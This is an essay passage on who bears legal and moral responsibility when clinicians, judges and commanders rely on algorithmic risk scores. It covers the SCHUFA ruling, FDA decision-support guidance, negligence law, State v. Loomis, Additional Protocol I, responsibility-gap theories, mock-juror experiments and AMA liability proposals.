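The Court went through the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the third condition, a significant effect on the person, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If the bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

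The Court also worried about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could have asked the bank, but it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same software could therefore be decision support at one hospital and an automated decision at another. Suppose a clinic sends home almost everyone whom a chest-pain score labels "low risk", without anyone looking further. By the Court's reasoning, the company that calculates the score may be making the decision, although it can't tell this from its own product. No court has to accept the comparison with credit scoring, but the reasoning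 applies fairly directly.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement between doctors and the score wouldn't prove strong reliance, because careful doctors would often agree with a good score anyway. Better evidence would be what doctors do when the score is wrong, or whether their decisions change when they don't see it.

### How clinical software avoids device regulation in the United States

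The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains these criteria. It is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
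2. It works with medical information of the kind that professionals discuss, such as symptoms, a single laboratory result or a colleague's written report.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

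A program that reads the chest-pain patient's heart tracing fails the first criterion. One that uses a cardiologist's written description of the tracing can meet the first two criteria. Software that fails a criterion can still be legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and, depending on the risk, require evidence before the company sells it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and which data they used. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted inputs. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient matches the criteria in the guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The bounds method would fit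 the recommendation on missing inputs well, but a system that treats a missing troponin result as normal without telling the user would go against it.

The FDA treats software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions as a medical device. It argues that professionals making such decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble can therefore avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. Software that advises whether to send the chest-pain patient to hospital today would almost certainly be one too. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and that the 2026 version mostly moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth.

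The third criterion favours lists of options over a single answer. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This wording leaves out how dangerous the alternatives are. A developer might consider a 6% chance of a serious disease highly improbable, although it is above the 5% threshold in the chest-pain example. The exclusion of time-critical uses reduces the danger, but not for slower diseases such as cancer.

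The test concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and it does not require doctors to carry out the review. It also rests on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, which the experiments on explanations support only weakly.

Software that advises patients or their carers can't use this exemption and meets the definition of a device. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against it under other policies.

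### The standard of care

A separate body of law determines whether a doctor has to compensate a harmed patient. In English-speaking countries, this is usually the law of negligence. The patient must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field, and that this caused the injury. Since the 1957 case of *Bolam*, English courts have generally accepted a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, although a later case lets them reject one that has no logical basis. American states word the standard differently, but their courts also rely heavily on expert evidence of accepted practice.

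A doctor can meet this standard and still be wrong. Sending home a patient with a 4% chance of a heart attack may be reasonable, even though 1 in 25 such patients is having one. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. With the values of 1 and 19 from the chest-pain example, this gives the same 5% threshold for referral. Courts rarely calculate this in medical cases, and nobody could say with confidence that 19 is the right number.

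In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied the ordinary standard to doctors who use AI in a *JAMA* article. They concluded that liability depends mainly on whether the doctor's action matched accepted practice, and much less on whether the doctor agreed with the software. The table applies their reasoning to cases where patients are harmed.

| The system's advice | The doctor | Likely result |
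|---|---|---|
| Accepted practice | Follows it | Not negligent |
| Accepted practice | Rejects it | Negligent, unless there was a good reason |
| A departure from accepted practice | Follows it | Negligent, unless there was a good reason |
| A departure from accepted practice | Rejects it | Not negligent, even if the advice was right |

It is therefore a poor defence for a doctor to say that the computer recommended the treatment. It is also a poor defence to say that they never trust the computer, if it recommended what any competent doctor would have done. The situation in the last row creates a bad incentive, because doctors are legally safest using the system to confirm what they would have done anyway. This wastes the system's advice in the cases where it is better than current practice.

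This could change as practice changes. If most competent doctors began using software to check a certain prescription, a doctor who didn't might fall below the standard. A warning can also alter what is reasonable in a particular case. After an alert that the patient's pulse hasn't been recorded, the doctor can't easily claim that they had no reason to measure it. They may still reject the alert, but a short note of the reason, written at the time, would be useful evidence that they considered it.

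### Risk scores in sentencing

American courts use software called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim but restricted how judges may use the score (opinion published by FindLaw).

A judge may consider the score when deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. The score must not determine whether the offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it must not be the deciding factor on whether community supervision would be safe. The judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

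Any report that contains a score must list these limits and give five written cautions:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The score rests on group data and identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
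- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The cautions give a judge reasons to doubt the score, but none of them gives the share of people rated "high risk" who reoffend, which a judge would need to know to decide how much weight the score deserves. The caution about group data applies to every statistical estimate, including the doctor's 10% for a heart attack.

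It is also hard to let a score count without letting it decide, because in a borderline case any factor that changes the outcome has in some sense decided it. Loomis's judge told a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court relied on this in upholding the sentence. The score therefore had no value of information for that decision. One justice wrote separately that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. Another wanted judges to explain its strengths and weaknesses on the record, and admitted that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

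Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the cautions in an experiment published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021. They showed 50 past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries and asked whether each defendant should get bail. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but they didn't change bail decisions or make people better at recognising who would reoffend. Plainer language didn't help, and neither did telling people that the predictions weren't very accurate. Warnings had a clear effect only when the researchers combined strong graphics with feedback and payment for correct answers. People then followed the advice less, but mainly in cases where it was closer to the truth.

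The participants weren't judges, and bail is a different decision from sentencing, so the result doesn't show that the cautions are useless in Wisconsin. But it conflicts with the student experiment in which a warning about a 20% error rate made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The student experiment measured whether people picked up a particular error, while the bail experiment measured whether they made better decisions overall, which is closer to what the court wanted.

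Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences, and those with lower scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Virginia intended judges to use the scores in sentencing, so the study doesn't test Wisconsin's cautions, but it gives reason to doubt that a judge will read a score and then give it no weight.

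### Verification and doubt in war

The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

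This rule determines in advance which choice is cautious. A commander who is unsure about a person's status must not attack them, whereas a doctor who is unsure about chest pain may have to act because waiting is dangerous. The treaty gives no probability at which doubt begins. States commonly interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States hasn't ratified it, but since 2023 its Defense Department's manual has instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

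The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, reads them more strictly. Its 1987 commentary accepts that commanders depend on what others tell them but still holds them responsible. It says that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting acknowledges that commanders can't reach the certainty required in a criminal trial, but says they need as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

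In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), the ICRC applied this to software that recommends targets. It accepts that such systems could help commanders protect civilians by collecting and analysing information faster, but warns that relying too much on their output could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. The legal duties belong to people, so a commander can't hand the judgement over to a program. Commanders need to understand the system's limits and have time to compare its output with other information. Lawyers at the ICRC have since argued for slowing the process down where necessary.

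An output alone is weak verification that a person is a fighter. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It correctly flags 90 of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 99 people. A commander who knew only that the system classifies 99% of civilians correctly might feel no doubt about a flagged person, even though more than half of the 189 people flagged are civilians.

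Checking the output helps only if the check adds new evidence. If the system flagged someone because of their phone contacts, an analyst who looks at the same contacts and finds them suspicious counts the same evidence twice, like the program that treated sweating and clammy skin as separate findings. Watching the person or asking a separate source could reveal an error that the phone data can't.

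### The requirements compared

The table lists each rule's requirements for decisions. The FDA's row describes what software must give a professional to avoid being regulated as a device.

| Rule | Information | Competence | Time | Authority to override | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Instructions on accuracy, limits and input data | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and support | No minimum | Overseers must be able to disregard, reverse or stop the system | System logs for at least six months |
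| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic, for the person affected | Not specified | Not specified | For decisions allowed by contract or consent, a right to human intervention and to contest the result | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| FDA guidance | Basis of the recommendation, validation and missing inputs | An explanation that the intended professional can understand | Enough for independent review, so no time-critical uses | The professional makes the final decision | None required of the professional |
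| Standard of care | Whatever a reasonable doctor would find out | That of a competent doctor in the same field | What is reasonable in the circumstances | The doctor may reject advice, and must if following it would be negligent | Medical notes, which also serve as evidence |
| *State v. Loomis* | Limits and five written cautions | Not specified | Not specified | The score can't determine prison or the severity of the sentence | The judge's independent reasons |
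| Additional Protocol I | Everything feasible to verify the target | Commanders must know the law and instruct their forces in it | What is feasible in the circumstances | The attack must stop if the target proves not to be military | None in Articles 50 and 57 |

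## Whether the person who decides can fairly be blamed

A person can lose a negligence case without deserving blame. The law holds a new doctor to the standard of a competent one, so an inexperienced doctor who did their best may still have to pay compensation. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had both knowledge and control. These conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that ignorance or force can excuse what a person does.

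The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or was in a position to know, that their choice could cause harm. The control condition requires that they could have chosen differently. A doctor therefore needs time to think, the authority to depart from the system's advice and a real alternative, such as a test the clinic can run. Both conditions can be partly met. Failing to meet one doesn't excuse people who caused that failure themselves, so a doctor who switched off the alerts isn't excused by the lack of an alert.

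A person can also be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. Being answerable means having to explain the decision, and a good enough explanation removes the blame.

### Four patients sent home

In each of these invented cases, a doctor sends home a patient with chest pain who turns out to have been having a heart attack.

Suppose a message on the screen shows a 20% chance of a heart attack, gives the patient's sweating as the reason and recommends hospital, but the doctor dismisses it without reading it. The case for blame is strong, because the doctor could have learned of the danger by reading one line and could have referred the patient. The case is weaker if the clinic allows so little time per patient that nobody could read the messages, and some of the blame then belongs to whoever set the schedule.

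Now suppose the system attaches "a serious cause cannot be excluded" to every patient's result. The warning then carries no information about this patient, so the probability of a heart attack stays at 10%. The doctor may still be at fault for sending home someone with a 10% risk, but would be equally at fault without the warning. The developer therefore can't fairly claim to have warned the doctor about this patient.

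If the system doesn't show that data are missing, the doctor may not know there is anything to check. For the patient with no troponin result, the software assumed a normal one and printed "2%". A family doctor who orders such tests herself would know that nobody ran this one, and should wonder where the 2% came from. A hospital doctor who relies on results from other departments may have no reason to suspect a gap. In that case, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the software to fill in the value without telling the user, or who bought it knowing that it did.

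Finally, suppose the system recommends hospital at a 10% risk, but the patient is the one who dreads hospitals, whose referral threshold is about 14%. The doctor explains the risk, agrees that the patient can go home and lists the signs that should bring them back. The patient turns out to be having a heart attack, and following the system's recommendation would have saved them from harm. The doctor's decision was still sound, because the risk was below this patient's threshold, even though one in ten patients sent home this way will be having a heart attack. The doctor should have to explain the decision, and has a good explanation. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for the tendency to judge people by results they couldn't control, and blaming this doctor would be an example.

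### The case for keeping responsibility with clinicians

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians should remain responsible for treatment decisions. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that this has no single correct answer. Real patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, or want something other than what the trial measured. Good medicine therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to take responsibility when it does.

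They also argue that having something at stake improves the decision. A doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choice would preserve their relationship if the outcome were bad.

This is a good argument for having an accountable person, but its condition is demanding. Parsons and Rodman say that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who approves recommendations without reading them doesn't meet that condition, and a doctor with 162 scans to read in a day may be unable to. The argument also doesn't show that only the clinician should be accountable. A developer can be held responsible for hiding the fact that a test result is missing, even if the doctor is accountable for the choice of treatment.

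### A gap in responsibility, or blame in the wrong place

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience as well as its original design. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or control what it did, neither meets the conditions for responsibility. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

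Matthias's argument applies most directly to machines that act alone. With decision support, a person makes the final choice, but a responsibility gap can still arise when the doctor had no way to detect an error and the developer couldn't have predicted it for that patient. One reply is that the developer can be responsible without having been able to predict the individual error. A company that has measured how often its software rates patients too low knows that some will come to harm, even if it can't say which ones. It can be responsible for selling the software anyway, and a company that never measured can be responsible for that failure. This reply closes much of the gap, but it doesn't cover rare errors that careful testing would have missed.

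The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about who gets blamed than about whether anyone does. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Coolant kept escaping, and much of the early blame fell on the operators. A doctor is in much the same position when a screen shows a risk of 2% but nobody has measured the patient's troponin.

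Elish's argument has some support in medicine. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to an assumption that the human operator controls how the technology is used. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed Dutch interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, a very small sample, in which the clinicians described limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. But the nearest human sometimes has plenty of control, for example a radiologist who has time to look again at a flagged scan.

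Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what a human role would need to include. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who use it. The suicide banner that disappeared when a patient mentioned normal blood results fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its effects. That person can be a designer, a manager or the user.

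For a clinic, this means that someone has to make sure that the alerts depend on real danger, that the doctor can see which inputs are missing, and that there is time to disagree. Making the doctor click "approve" isn't enough. A California law moves in this direction by requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. The theory doesn't specify how much time or understanding is enough, so people can still disagree about whether the control in a given clinic was meaningful.

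### How mock jurors assign blame

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge radiologists who disagree with AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied whether AI had found the abnormality and whether the jurors learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

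| What the jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, plus how often its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, plus how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when AI was not mentioned. The share was higher when the radiologist missed a bleed that AI had caught. Disclosing the AI's error rates clearly reduced that share in the brain-bleed case, but the smaller reductions in the cancer case were not statistically significant.

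Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic when they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the results for flagged scans, but the results for scans that the AI also missed have a simpler explanation. If the AI's "clear" results are rarely wrong, a radiologist who agreed with one had good reason to be confident.

Some extra blame for ignoring a correct flag is reasonable, because the flag gave the radiologist evidence. How much depends on the error rate. Suppose half of an AI's flags are false, and a radiologist reading alone misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. If the two make their mistakes independently, a flagged scan that the radiologist reads as clear still has a

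0.5 × 0.10/(0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 9.5%

chance of showing a bleed. That would normally justify another look, so an AI that is wrong half the time doesn't excuse a radiologist who simply dismissed the flag. If 80% of flags are false, the chance is only about 2.6%, and dismissing one is much easier to defend.

Jurors also know the outcome when they judge the decision. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors have had an abnormality pointed out to them and can see it themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A correct AI flag probably makes them even harder to convince, since it shows that the abnormality could be detected at the time.

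The order of work also affects jurors' verdicts. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment with 282 participants. In every version, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The first reading is some evidence of care, but in both versions the radiologist had the same warning before the final decision and the patient suffered the same harm. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect itself in court without making its radiologists any more accurate, and the extra reading would take time.

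An experiment about cancer treatment had less worrying results for doctors who disagree with AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told 1,202 American adults about a patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table rearranges their average ratings.

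| | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

AI support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. So people counted disagreement with AI against a doctor, but only modestly, and every average rating was above the midpoint of 4. The results also suggest that AI support gives some protection to a doctor who departs from accepted practice, although legal theory treats the departure as risky. A sample of 248 German physicians, whose colleagues serve as expert witnesses in German courts, also rated accepting the AI's advice as more reasonable overall.

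These participants read short summaries online. Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with each other, which could reduce or increase the effect of AI.

### Why blame can lead to needless tests

Bernstein told Axios that one concern is defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves. Doctors have this incentive because the patient or an insurer pays for an unneeded scan, while the doctor faces the lawsuit after a missed bleed.

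The flagged scan has a 2.6% chance of a bleed. If an unneeded repeat scan counts as a loss of 1 and a missed bleed as a loss of 19, repeating the scan has an expected loss of 0.97 and leaving it has an expected loss of about 0.5, so the radiologist should leave it. If the radiologist adds 30 to the loss for a missed bleed because a lawsuit might follow, the expected loss of leaving it rises to about 1.3, and the radiologist orders another scan. The decision threshold has fallen from 5% to 1/(1 + 49) = 2%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

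This complicates Parsons and Rodman's claim that a personal stake improves decisions. Fear of a lawsuit gives a doctor a stake in avoiding only one of the two kinds of error that patients want to avoid. Courts see the same one-sided sample, because hardly anyone sues over a follow-up scan that found nothing. However, the experiments measured only jurors' judgements, so they don't show how many extra tests doctors order. Some of those tests would also be worthwhile, as in the case with a 9.5% chance of a bleed.

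### Moving liability to vendors and hospitals

A vendor can sometimes avoid liability by leaving the final decision to the doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If Elish is right, we should expect contracts like this, which name the doctor as the decision-maker whether or not the doctor could have spotted the error.

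Doctors want the rules changed. In a survey by the AMA (2026), the American Medical Association, 81% of physicians used AI in their work, and clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory actions they considered essential for trust. On 9 November 2026 the association's House of Delegates adopted a policy with several parts:

- Physicians should have protection when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
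- They should also have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice, NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports.
- Vendors should be liable for defective products, and hospitals, insurers or vendors should be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

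The association's best argument is about missing data. An AI system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check which data it used. The vendor can fix this for every patient by having the system show what is missing, while a doctor can at best catch the problem one patient at a time. Making the vendor pay gives it a reason to fix it. Hospitals also control things that doctors don't, such as whether radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's result.

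In Britain, Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, makes a similar argument. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the organisation's warning that a clinician could face a claim for rejecting good advice and become the "liability sink" for following bad advice. Medical Protection wants to close a gap in product liability law. This law lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but courts in England and Wales have not treated standalone software as a product for this purpose.

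Putting all the liability on the manufacturer, however, would give up the flexibility of negligence law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, points out that negligence law can adapt to the facts of each case. Phillips notes that strict liability is still attractive because it can be very hard to prove what caused an error when several companies contributed to an opaque system. Under the American proposal, the same difficulty could leave some patients with nobody to claim from, if the law protects the doctor but the patient still has to prove that the software was defective.

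Another objection is that the two protections for physicians, if interpreted broadly, would cover both a doctor who follows bad advice without checking it and a doctor who dismisses a specific, correct warning without reading it, even though the second doctor had both knowledge and control. Unless legislators exclude careless decisions, the protections would remove a reason to read warnings, just as the threat of a lawsuit creates a reason to order too many tests. The protections would be fair to a doctor who overruled the system for a good reason, but ordinary negligence law should already protect that doctor, at least if jurors can set aside what happened afterwards.

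The association's own guidance from a month earlier is closer to the two conditions for blame. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the guidance would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, the vendor would be responsible for a hidden gap in the data, the hospital for an impossible workload and the doctor for ignoring a clear warning. The rule is harder to apply than a blanket shield because someone has to establish what each party knew and could have done.
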